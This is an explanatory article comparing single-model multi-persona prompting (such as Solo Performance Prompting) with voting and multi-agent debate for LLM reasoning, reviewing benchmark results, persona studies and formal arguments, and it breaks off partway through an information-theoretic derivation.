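# Can One Language Model Prompted to Take Several Perspectives Match a Multi-Agent System at Reasoning?

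## The claim, and the setups it compares

A large language model is a program that continues a text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Such models can work through problems in arithmetic, logic and planning, and researchers have tried to make them reason better by running several copies together. The copies debate an answer, or each takes on part of the job, such as planning or checking. This takes more computation than asking one model once. Some researchers think a capable model can get the same benefit alone by writing as several experts or critics in its own output. Whether that is true depends largely on which setups are compared.

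*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem that asks for the total number of gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. Two copies of ChatGPT first tried the problem separately. One mixed up the relations between the stones, tried a few values for the number of rubies, and answered 225. The other answered 595. Du and colleagues then showed each copy the other's solution and asked for an updated answer. The first copy now had the rubies right but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds and answered 560, while the second kept its answer of 595. After one more exchange, both answered 595.

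The group reached the right answer, but it's not obvious why. The second copy was right from the beginning, so a user who happened to ask it first would not have needed the group. A user who asked ten copies and took the most common answer might also have found 595. And the first copy might have caught its own mistake if someone had told it to reread its work as a sceptical maths teacher.

### Context, chain of thought, reasoning models and personas

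A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next word: the question, any instructions, and whatever it has written so far. Two copies of the same model differ only in their contexts and in chance variation in the words they pick. Ordinary computer code, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, decides which text goes into which context. An "agent" in a group is therefore often just another call to the same model with a different context.

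A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrated it with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a solved example with only its answer, the model wrongly replied 27. When the solved example included its steps, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. To test whether the extra length alone explained the improvement, they had models print a row of dots in place of the reasoning. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. So, at least for the models of 2022, writing more tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) didn't help unless those tokens contained reasoning.

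Developers have since trained models to have this habit. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well, to train a reasoning model to write long reasoning before it answers. One example is DeepSeek-R1, described by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The written reasoning is called a reasoning trace, and according to *Think Less, Locally* (2026), such traces contain hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks. A single output therefore already includes some of the criticism that a second agent might supply, so one reasoning model is harder for a group to beat than one copy of ChatGPT was in 2023.

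A persona is a role that someone tells a model to speak as. It can be an expert, such as a film buff, or an audience, such as a ten-year-old child.

### Five setups

The comparisons in this field involve five arrangements, which run from no separation between the voices to complete separation.

1. One output with several personas. A user instructs one model to voice several viewpoints and reconcile them as it writes. This is multi-perspective prompting. An early version is Solo Performance Prompting (SPP), which Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* and in which the model picks its own personas.
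2. One conversation with changing roles. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, take the instructions that a group's members would have received and append them one at a time to a single conversation. The code adds "you are the reviewer" or the like at the end of everything written so far, the model replies in that role, and the code adds the next instruction.
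3. Several independent samples with a vote. The same model answers the same question many times, no copy sees another's answer, and the most common answer wins.
4. Separate contexts on the same model. Several copies each have their own context and pass messages to one another. This is a homogeneous multi-agent system.
5. Separate contexts on different models. This is a heterogeneous multi-agent system. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, for instance, ran committees that combined GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, three models from different families, alongside committees of a single model.

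Multi-perspective prompting and the single conversation with changing roles both count as single-agent systems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines such a system by its "solitary reasoning locus", meaning that one model instance controls one sequential loop, even if it uses tools or criticises its own work. A multi-agent system has several instances that communicate.

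Researchers disagree on whether voting is a single-agent or multi-agent method. Du and colleagues label it "multi-agent" in their results. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, a review from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, groups it with single-agent techniques. Kim and colleagues include isolated agents with pooled outputs among their types of multi-agent system. Voting is better treated as separate from both, since the copies of the model exchange no messages. Otherwise, "a single agent matches debate" could mean either that one output did as well as the group or that a vote among forty outputs did.

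In a single context, every step of the reasoning can draw on everything before it. Agents with separate contexts have to compress what they know into messages, and Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss a "coordination tax". Separation may still help by making opinions more independent. When one output contains several personas, the second persona's opinion is generated with the first one's already in context, while two separate copies at least start without being exposed to each other's mistakes.

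Personas are also distinct from separate contexts, and a system can have either without the other. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns against confusing them. Names can be misleading here, since a well-known debate framework called Multi-Persona uses separate agents. Du and colleagues combined the two by telling their debating copies to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of exam knowledge, rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. With 100 questions and an uncertainty of more than four points on the first figure, this is weak evidence at best that the personas helped.

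### Voting: self-consistency

The standard form of voting is self-consistency, from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It has three steps. The user prompts a model to write a chain of thought. The model then produces many of them, with some randomness in the choice of words so that they take different routes. Last, the code discards the reasoning and counts the final answers. If $a_i$ is the answer at the end of sample $i$ out of $m$, the method returns the answer $a$ that maximises

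$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

that is, the one with the most samples behind it.

Voting works if the model's wrong answers differ from one another. In the treasure chest problem, mistakes can lead to many answers, including 225 and 560, but correct reasoning always leads to 595. The vote fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. It also requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters much better than essays.

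With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Those scores are now dated, but the method is still used as a baseline because it gives one model extra computation without any communication between the samples.

### Debate, step by step

Multi-agent debate adds the communication. Du and colleagues run it as follows.

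1. Each agent receives the question and answers it independently.
2. The code copies the other agents' full replies, reasoning included, into each agent's context and asks for an updated answer that treats them as additional advice.
3. Each agent writes a new answer. The exchange and the revision then repeat for a set number of rounds.
4. The system reads off the final answer. The agents have usually converged by then, and if they haven't, many later versions take a majority vote or let a further agent decide.

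Du and colleagues tested this on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, mostly with three agents and two rounds, where the independent answers count as the first round. Accuracy on 100 problems of each kind was:

| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Several agents, majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
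| Several agents, debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

On grade-school maths, voting alone accounts for half of debate's eight-point gain, and the other half is within the margin of error. The arithmetic result is harder to attribute to voting, because debate beat the vote by almost 13 points. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one, which a vote over the initial answers cannot do. Some debates also converged on a wrong answer, which every agent confidently affirmed.

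Later work has been less favorable to debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 small open models and found that debate beat a single answer but tied with or lost to a vote with the same generation budget.

How much the agents revise seems to depend on the models and the questions. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. In Qian's committees of 2026 models, members answering 50 opinion questions ended with the option they had started with in over 90% of comparisons. Agents can therefore voice a lot of disagreement without changing their positions. Opinion questions have no correct answer to converge on, though, so this doesn't show that debate has no effect on maths.

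### Systems built on roles

In many multi-agent systems, the agents have different jobs. A planner breaks the question into steps, a solver works on them, a critic or sceptic looks for errors, and a judge or aggregator decides on the final answer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested one version in which two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the full question, and an aggregator combines their responses. In the Multi-Persona framework, an "angel" defends an answer, a "devil" opposes it, and a judge picks the winner. In AgentVerse, a recruiter agent selects experts to suit the problem.

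The idea of many minds in one goes back to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, or "agents", each mindless by itself. Du and colleagues name the book as their inspiration, although their agents are complete language models.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that one model can replace a group may mean any of three things.

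One claim is that a single-agent system reasons as well as a multi-agent one. Xu and colleagues argue this for homogeneous systems, in which all the agents run on the same model. They reason that these agents have the same abilities and differ only in their instructions and tools, so one agent should be able to play every role in turn. The argument doesn't apply to heterogeneous systems, where one model may contain knowledge that another lacks.

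Another claim, the idea behind SPP, is that one agent is enough because it simulates several perspectives. To test this causal claim, researchers have to run the same model with and without the personas and keep everything else the same, including the amount of text it writes.

The last is that multi-agent gains come mostly from extra computation. On this view, debate helps because it makes the model produce more reasoning, and the same amount of reasoning in another form would help about as much.

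One of these claims can be true when another is false. If one model writes a long, plain chain of thought and ties with a debate, then one agent was enough, and personas played no part. If a vote over ten samples ties with a debate, that supports the extra-computation claim, but it doesn't show that one output is enough, because the vote used ten. If SPP beats an ordinary prompt, that doesn't show how SPP compares with a group, because no group was tested.

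### What it means to match

Matching a multi-agent system can mean reaching the same accuracy, the same accuracy per token, or the same accuracy for the same money. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for auditing such comparisons, separates six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, waiting time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. These don't always increase together. Agents that work in parallel may finish sooner than one long chain of thought but cost more. Two systems that use the same number of tokens can also cost different amounts, because a single conversation can reuse the stored computation for text it has already processed, while separate contexts often have to process the same text again.

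The choice of measure can also favor one setup over another. Tran and Kiela give each setup the same budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. Messages that one agent reads from another therefore don't count toward the budget, though a limit on total tokens would include them.

Without any such control, groups nearly always get more computation. A pipeline with three roles makes two or three model calls at each step where one agent makes one, as Dylan, Brennan and Kelly (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, point out. Debate is more expensive again, because the agents also read each other. For $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, where each agent reads only its peers' latest replies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out that one debate uses as many tokens as

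$$KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

independent samples, where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. Take three agents and two rounds, with answers twice as long as the question, so that $r$ is 2/3. The debate then costs as much as ten samples. A comparison with one answer gives the group ten times the tokens, and even a vote among three gets less than a third of what the debate uses.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for such cases deliberately sets different conditions for crediting a group with a gain and for ruling one out. A group gets credit only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the resource in question. To rule a gain out, it is enough that a baseline did at least as well as the group without using more of the resource. By that standard, the 13-point lead over voting in the 2023 arithmetic test does not establish whether communication helped, because voting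 used far fewer tokens.

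## One prompt that stages several personas

Solo Performance Prompting is the best-known way to get a group discussion out of one model. Wang and colleagues proposed it in 2023, when systems such as Camel gave each role to a separate copy of a model. They wanted the benefits of collaboration, which they call "cognitive synergy", from a single call.

### How the method works

The prompt asks the model to go through three stages.

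1. Persona identification. The model reads the task and lists the participants it thinks the task needs. One of them is always "AI Assistant (you)", who leads.
2. Brainstorming. Writing as each of the other participants in turn, the model notes relevant facts and advice before it drafts anything.
3. Drafting and criticism. As the AI Assistant, the model writes a draft. It then comments on the draft as each of the others and revises it, and it repeats this until every participant is satisfied.

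Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a writing task that draws on the Zelda video games, the Harry Potter films and the albums of the Taiwanese singer Jay Chou. Among other things, the text has to mention the last song on Chou's second album. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 left out information and got facts wrong. With SPP, it listed a "Jay Chou Fan" among the participants. Writing as the fan in the brainstorming stage, it named the song, "An Jing" ("Silence"). The AI Assistant's draft could then use the title, and in the criticism stage the model wrote as the fan again to check that the song was in the story.

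The same model writes every part, so the fan persona adds no knowledge. With the persona, though, the model retrieves the song title in a line devoted to Jay Chou, before it has to continue a plot.

In symbols, let $x$ be the task, $\mathcal{M}$ the model, $y$ the final answer, and $\|$ the joining of two texts end to end. Then

$$y = \mathcal{M}\big(p_{spp} \,\|\, x \,\|\, z_p \,\|\, \{z_b^1, \dots, z_b^m\} \,\|\, \{z_s^0, z_f^1, \dots, z_f^m\}_{j=1..n}\big).$$

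Here $p_{spp}$ is the fixed prompt, $z_p$ is the list of participants, and the $z_b$ are the brainstorming remarks of the $m$ participants other than the leader. In each of $n$ rounds, $z_s^0$ is the leader's draft and the $z_f$ are the comments on it. The model writes the final answer after the prompt, the task and all the discussion it has written.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues write chain of thought as

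$$y = \mathcal{M}\big(p_{cot} \,\|\, x \,\|\, \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}\big).$$

SPP is a chain of thought whose intermediate text has speaker names and a set order, so it makes sense to ask whether the names or the order account for any improvement in reasoning.

The fixed prompt also contains two worked examples. One is a Game of 24, where the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 6, 12, 1 and 1. The AI Assistant proposes several wrong solutions, a Math Expert explains what is wrong with each, and they arrive at 6 × (1 + 1) + 12. (The expert's last check mistakenly says "12 + 12 = 12".) The other is a poem about quantum computers for a ten-year-old. A child persona objects to the word "perplex", and the AI Assistant rewrites the poem in simpler words.

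### Results on GPT-4

Wang and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on three tasks.

- Trivia Creative Writing asks for a short story that contains the answers to 5 or 10 trivia questions. There are 100 stories of each length. A program searches each story for the correct answers, and the score is the share it finds.
- Codenames Collaborative has 50 word games. The model first acts as a spymaster, who picks a one-word hint for some target words, and then as a guesser, who tries to find them in a longer list. For "kick" and "rope", the SPP spymaster chose "jump" and the guesser found both words. With chain of thought the hint was "sport", and the guesser found only "kick".
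- Logic Grid Puzzle has 200 puzzles about who lives in which of two to five houses.

One of the baselines was Self-Refine, in which the model answers, criticises its answer in a second call and revises it in a third. The scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Trivia, 5 questions | Trivia, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
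| Chain of thought | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| Self-Refine | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| SPP | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

SPP scored highest on every task, but some of its leads are more solid than others. Its 7.7-point lead on 10-question trivia is solid, since it was measured over 1,000 questions and is more than four standard errors if the questions are treated as independent. Wang and colleagues also ran the 5-question version three times, and SPP's lowest score (79.8) was above the standard prompt's highest (75.6).

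The lead over chain of thought on the logic puzzles is 2.5 points, or five puzzles out of 200. At an accuracy of around 67%, the standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.33 / 200} \approx 3.3 \text{ points},$$

and for the difference between two unrelated scores it is about 4.7. Both methods attempted the same puzzles, and each score is an average of two runs, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller. Even so, five puzzles are too few to separate the methods.

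SPP was tested in two runs, one of which began the prompt with a generic system message telling the model that it was an AI assistant that helps people find information. With that message, chain of thought beat SPP on the puzzles by 69.5 to 66.3. Without it, SPP won by 70.4 to 62.1. On Codenames, SPP beat the standard prompt by 82.5 to 74.5 with the message and lost by 75.5 to 76.3 without it. If a generic message can reverse these two rankings, they are weak evidence about the effect of personas. On trivia, SPP won in both runs by similar margins.

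### Whether the personas caused the gain

Wang and colleagues tested two variants to find out which parts of the method matter. In SPP-Profile, the model names each persona and then describes its expertise. Scores were 0.8 to 3.5 points lower than with names alone. SPP-Fixed-Persona allows only two participants, "AI Assistant" and "Expert". It scored lower than SPP on every task (75.9 against 84.7 on 10-question trivia, 38.1 against 79.0 on Codenames). Wang and colleagues concluded that specific personas chosen to suit the task work better than general ones.

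Much of that gap arose because GPT-4, when given the fixed personas, sometimes stopped in the middle of the discussion, as if waiting for a user to reply, and never gave an answer. This happened in 37 of the 50 Codenames games when the system message was present. It was much rarer on most tasks without the message, so those runs are the better comparison. The last column below excludes the unfinished outputs, on the assumption that they scored zero.

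| Task, no system message | Standard prompt | SPP | Fixed personas | Unfinished | Fixed personas, finished only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, 5 questions | 73.6 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 0 of 100 | 79.6 |
| Trivia, 10 questions | 76.8 | 84.2 | 81.3 | 1 of 100 | 82.1 |
| Codenames | 76.3 | 75.5 | 66.0 | 4 of 50 | 71.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 58.6 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 15 of 200 | 70.6 |

On short trivia and logic puzzles, GPT-4 with a nameless "Expert" did as well as GPT-4 with the tailor-made personas of SPP, when it finished its answer. On 10-question trivia, the "Expert" version achieved about two-thirds of SPP's gain over the standard prompt. So the format of brainstorming, drafting and checking seems to account for most of the improvement, and the choice of personas for a smaller part.

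Another result supports this. When the story had to include the answer to only one trivia question, all the prompting methods did about equally well. If a "Film Expert" persona let the model recall films it couldn't otherwise recall, the persona should have helped with a single film question too. A simpler explanation is that recalling ten unrelated facts while writing a coherent story is hard, and brainstorming puts the facts on the page first. The chain-of-thought prompt only told GPT-4 to make a plan and then write, and GPT-4 often planned the story sensibly but still got the facts wrong. Wang and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, which is a prompt without personas that says "answer the ten questions, then write the story".

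Another problem with the comparison is that SPP's prompt includes two examples that show the model how to catch and fix a mistake, while the chain-of-thought prompts had nothing like them. SPP did worse on all three tasks without one of these, the poem example, so the examples do help. Wang and colleagues call SPP "zero-shot", which normally means that the prompt contains no solved examples. Presumably they use the term because the same two examples serve for every task and neither comes from the test tasks.

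They also chose hard trivia questions by keeping those that a much smaller model had answered wrongly. Since the filter wasn't GPT-4, it doesn't obviously favor any one prompt. But it means the 7.7-point gain applies to relatively obscure facts, and easier questions would leave less room for improvement.

Most importantly for the comparison with groups, none of the baselines is a multi-agent system. Wang and colleagues list Camel and similar systems in a table of features but don't run them, and they leave a version of SPP with separate agents to future work. Their results therefore show only that a staged discussion can beat plainer prompts on GPT-4. (It didn't on the weaker models they tried.)

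### Later reruns

Other researchers have since used SPP as a baseline, usually under the name "MultiPersona". (This is not the angel-and-devil debate framework with almost the same name.) In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues list scores for it on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. At first sight they show a perfect tie with chain of thought:

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | MultiPersona |
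|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.3 ± 1.2 | 89.1 ± 0.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 73.3 ± 0.0 | 73.3 ± 0.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 87.1 ± 0.1 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 50.9 ± 0.3 | 50.9 ± 0.3 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several articles) | 71.2 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 78.9 ± 0.4 | 78.9 ± 0.4 |

The tie looks like an error. Five of the six means are equal to the last digit, and on three benchmarks the standard deviations over three runs match too. Two methods that write different text would almost never match this closely. The most likely explanation is that someone copied part of one row into the other. Xu and colleagues give separate costs for MultiPersona, so they probably did run it. A neighbouring row also looks odd, because a vote over five chains of thought gets 37.7 on MATH, 13 points less than a single chain.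 It's safest not to use these scores.

*AFlow* (2024), which introduced an automatic search for good workflows, independently tested MultiPersona as a baseline on the same model, averaging three runs. Over the same six benchmarks, though not exactly the same questions, MultiPersona averaged 75.1, against 72.8 for a direct answer, 74.7 for chain of thought and 76.0 for a vote over five chains of thought. It was 2.0 points better than chain of thought on MATH and 4.1 points worse on DROP. The gap on DROP is another reason to distrust the identical DROP scores in the later table. *AFlow* sometimes calls the method "MultiPersona Debate", so its implementation may not have followed the original prompt exactly.

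The same source reports HumanEval scores for three stronger models. Compared with chain of thought, MultiPersona scored the same on DeepSeek-V2.5, 1.6 points higher on GPT-4o and 1.6 points lower on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HumanEval, 1.6 points is two or three problems, so these differences look like noise.

Xu and colleagues also ran the open model Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval, and this time the scores differed. MultiPersona solved 84.7% of the problems, chain of thought 83.5% and a vote over five chains 83.7%. The 1.2-point lead over chain of thought is again about two problems. MultiPersona wrote an average of 846 tokens per problem and took 32 seconds, compared with 74 tokens and 2.6 seconds for chain of thought. Even if the lead were real, we couldn't attribute it to the personas, because MultiPersona also wrote about eleven times as many tokens.

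Together, the reruns suggest that on standard maths, coding and reading benchmarks, staged personas do about as well as a plain chain of thought and no better than a vote among a few answers. None of the reruns includes a task like Trivia Creative Writing, where SPP had its clearest success.

### Whether expert personas make a model more accurate

SPP relies on the idea that a model answers questions about films better when it writes as a film expert. Researchers have mostly tested this with one persona at a time, which makes the effect easier to isolate.

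The most thorough test is *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). It tested nine open models of between 2 and 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in total, covering facts, maths and logic. Each model answered with no persona, with a fixed expert persona such as "an expert in biology", and with expert personas that another model had written after reading the question. The written personas had three levels of specialisation, for example history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation.

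The persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, though "no significant difference" was common. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B with experts of the middle degree of specialization, where accuracy rose significantly on 37% of tasks and fell on none. With the narrowest experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on only half as many. Across models, experts tended to help or make no difference in history, and to hurt or make no difference in physics and engineering.

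Averaged over models and tasks, each step toward a narrower specialism added 0.8 percentage points, which gives some support to Wang and colleagues' preference for specific personas. The effect is real but small, and part of it may not come from role-play, because a label such as "expert in properties of the ceiling function" also gives the model information about the question's topic.

Irrelevant details did more damage. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models that they had a certain name or favorite color, which should make no difference to a maths problem. Accuracy dropped by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure reflects only the most harmful name or color in each set, so it overstates the typical effect, but the average effect was also significantly negative. Larger models were no more robust. This may be relevant to SPP-Profile, where the extra descriptions added possible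 distractions without improving accuracy.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) also reports discouraging results on factual accuracy. In its tests of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, expert prompts cut scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 13 to 26 points depending on the group of subjects. Random prompts, used as a control, lowered scores by almost the same amount, so the expertise itself probably isn't the cause. This small model may perform worse with any added role text. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades open-ended answers out of ten, expert prompts left the average nearly unchanged (6.73 against 6.78), with gains in some categories and losses in others.

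Two other 2026 papers reach similar conclusions about the field. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* calls the findings mixed and cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which personas did not reliably improve factual answers. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* describes the effects on benchmark accuracy as small, hard to predict, and variable from question to question. This variation may be usable. The same paper describes a method that improves reasoning accuracy by producing one answer with a persona and one without, then selecting between them. Choosing between two separate answers is closer to sampling than to a discussion.

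These tests undermine the explanation that naming an expert helps the model draw on that expert's knowledge. Several personas together could still do something that one can't. For example, a critic that catches an error could be useful even if no expert label improves recall.

### Personas against social bias

In one area, social bias, the choice of perspectives is more directly connected to the error. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses personas to counter social stereotypes. A typical question from BBQ, the paper's main test, describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. The description doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "can't be determined", but a model that relies on stereotypes picks the grandfather. In other versions, the description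 does include the answer, and the model should give it.

The method creates three personas for each question, one for each of the two groups involved and one neutral member of the public. Each answers independently, then reads all the responses and revises, for three rounds. In a final call, the model reads the last responses without a persona and decides. In Chen and colleagues' example, the teenager and the neutral observer both blame the grandfather in every round, so a majority vote would have been wrong, but the model correctly chooses "can't be determined" in the final call.

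Bias on the questions with no determinable answer is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of counter-stereotyped ones,

$$\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}} - n_{\text{counter}}}{n},$$

so zero is best. Where the text does give the answer, bias is the model's accuracy when the truth fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when it doesn't. The table shows averages over both kinds of question for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

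| Method | Accuracy, 8B | Bias, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Bias, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 75.0% | 0.074 | 89.3% | 0.031 |
| One prompt asking for both groups' perspectives | 69.8% | 0.083 | 74.1% | 0.014 |
| Self-consistency, standard prompt | 77.4% | 0.076 | 92.7% | 0.030 |
| Debate without personas | 83.2% | 0.076 | 90.4% | 0.009 |
| Multi-Persona Thinking | 89.1% | 0.058 | 92.8% | 0.005 |

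Multi-Persona Thinking counts here as a homogeneous multi-agent system with personas, not as multi-perspective prompting, because each persona has its own system prompt and produces its first answer without seeing the others, and the code passes messages between them. The condition closest to SPP, a single prompt asking for both perspectives, lowered accuracy by 5 points on the smaller model and 15 on the larger one, although it reduced bias on the larger one. Unlike SPP, that prompt has no examples or rounds of criticism, so the result doesn't prove that a fuller staged discussion would also fail.

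The comparison with ordinary debate is more favorable to personas. Both methods use three agents on the same model, and the version with contrasting identities was more accurate and less biased at both model sizes. The choice of personas also matters. When Chen and colleagues removed the neutral one, accuracy on the 8B model fell from 89.0% to 77.8%. Extra computation doesn't seem to fully explain the results, because a vote over 15 samples on that model used more computation and still scored lower.

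The improvement comes mostly from the model declining to guess. On BBQ questions where the text contains the answer, the 8B model scored 87.6% with Multi-Persona Thinking and 90.0% with the standard prompt. These results show that contrasting perspectives can stop a model from jumping to a conclusion, but they don't show better reasoning on problems with a definite solution.

### Where staged personas help

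The tasks that seem to benefit most have several separate requirements that a writer could lose track of. The 10-question story is one such task. The poem in SPP's own prompt shows how personas might help elsewhere, as the child persona applies the requirement "suitable for a ten-year-old" by objecting to a particular word.

An experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Olea, Tucker and colleagues, in *Evaluating Persona Prompting for Question Answering Tasks*, fits this pattern. They sorted question sets by how many different answers would be acceptable, and found that single expert personas did better on the more open ones, such as financial advice and brainstorming. Personas helped little on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 scored 68% on a test of common sense without a persona, 56% with an expert invented for each question, and 63% with a round table of separate agents. Each method got its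 own random sample of questions, so small differences mean little. GPT-4 graded the open answers by their similarity to a reference answer, which may miss better answers that differ from the reference.

For maths, logic and programming, there is no good evidence that staging a discussion among personas works better than telling the same model to think step by step. A single model may still match a multi-agent system on such problems, but the personas would probably not be the reason.

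## What mathematical arguments show about splitting one model into several agents

Benchmark results depend on the models, prompts and questions tested. A proof would be more general, and several researchers have offered one. The central step of each proof is sound, so how far each proof applies in practice depends on whether its assumptions fit the systems people run.

### One model that plays every role in turn

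*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* contains a proposition that a single agent can simulate any homogeneous multi-agent system. It concerns the transcript, which is the full record of messages and tool results. Let $b$ be the model, $h_{t-1}$ the history before step $t$, and $p_{i_t}$ the instructions for the role whose turn it is. At each step, the code picks a role, the model writes a message

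$$m_t \sim b(\cdot \mid p_{i_t}, h_{t-1}),$$

and the code adds the message and any tool result to the history. The proposition has three conditions:

- A tool always gives the same result for the same input.
- The choice of the next role and tool depends only on the visible history and tool outputs.
- The model picks its words by a fixed rule, such as always taking the likeliest one, or both systems use the same random numbers.

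Under these conditions, the single agent and the group produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Both systems start from the same task, so their histories match at step 0. Suppose they match up to step $t-1$. The code then picks the same role in both, and the model receives the same instructions and history, so it writes any given message with the same probability. The tools also return the same results, so the histories match at step $t$ too.

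The gap in the proof is its assumption that every agent reads the same full history, $h_{t-1}$. This is true of some pipelines, such as one where a reviewer sees everything the planner and solver wrote, but not of a vote or the first round of a debate, where agents answer without seeing each other's answers. If one model plays three debaters in turn in a single conversation, or writes as three personas in a single output, it writes the later answers with the earlier ones already in its context.

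The paper's own implementation doesn't meet the assumption either, because every role's input includes the whole conversation so far. In one workflow on programming problems, Qwen-3 8B received an average of 2,302 input tokens per problem when the roles ran as separate calls and 3,269 when they ran as a single conversation. The proposition doesn't cover these two versions because their inputs differed. The single agent did about as well as the multi-agent version on most of the paper's benchmarks, but that's an experimental result and doesn't follow from the proof.

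The code could restore the match by hiding earlier answers from each new role, but each role would then have its own context, making the system multi-agent.

### What copying does to a vote

A small example shows why it matters whether the personas can read each other. Suppose three agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time. At least two of them are right with probability

$$3(0.6)^2(0.4) + (0.6)^3 = 0.648.$$

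Now suppose that three personas answer in one output. The second and third each repeat the first answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise answer afresh. If the first answer is right, each later persona is right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and the majority is wrong only if both of them are wrong, which has probability 0.08² = 0.0064. If the first answer is wrong, each later persona is right with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and both have to be right to rescue the vote, which has probability 0.0144. Overall, the majority is right with probability

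$$0.6(1 - 0.0064) + 0.4(0.0144) \approx 0.602.$$

The vote has lost nearly all of its 4.8-point gain, even though each persona alone is still right 60% of the time. With a copying rate of $c$, the majority is right with probability $0.6 + 0.048(1-c)^2$, so copying half the time removes three-quarters of the gain.

The rate of 0.8 is an illustration. Separate copies of one model aren't fully independent either, because they tend to make the same mistakes, so the real difference between the two setups is probably smaller.

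The example also assumes that the personas copy earlier answers without checking them. Suppose instead that a second persona checks the first answer, keeps it 95% of the time when it's right, and corrects it 30% of the time when it's wrong. The checked answer is right with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69, which is better than the vote of three independent agents. So reading earlier answers can help or hurt, depending on how well the model checks them.

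### Why messages can't add information

Tran and Kiela argue for single agents on the basis of information theory. Their argument starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty about the correct answer $Y$:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

If the answer is one of four equally likely cities, the entropy is 2 bits. The mutual information between the answer and a text $C$ is the average amount by which reading $C$ reduces that uncertainty:

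$$I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C).$$

A text that settles the answer carries 2 bits about it, and a text that narrows it down to two cities carries 1 bit.

Let $C$ be the full context of a single agent, and let $M = g(C)$ be the messages that agents in a group pass on. Writing a message may involve some randomness, but the writer knows nothing about $Y$ except through $C$. We can split the information in $C$ and $M$ together in two ways:

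$$I(Y;C,M) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;M \mid C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C \mid M).$$

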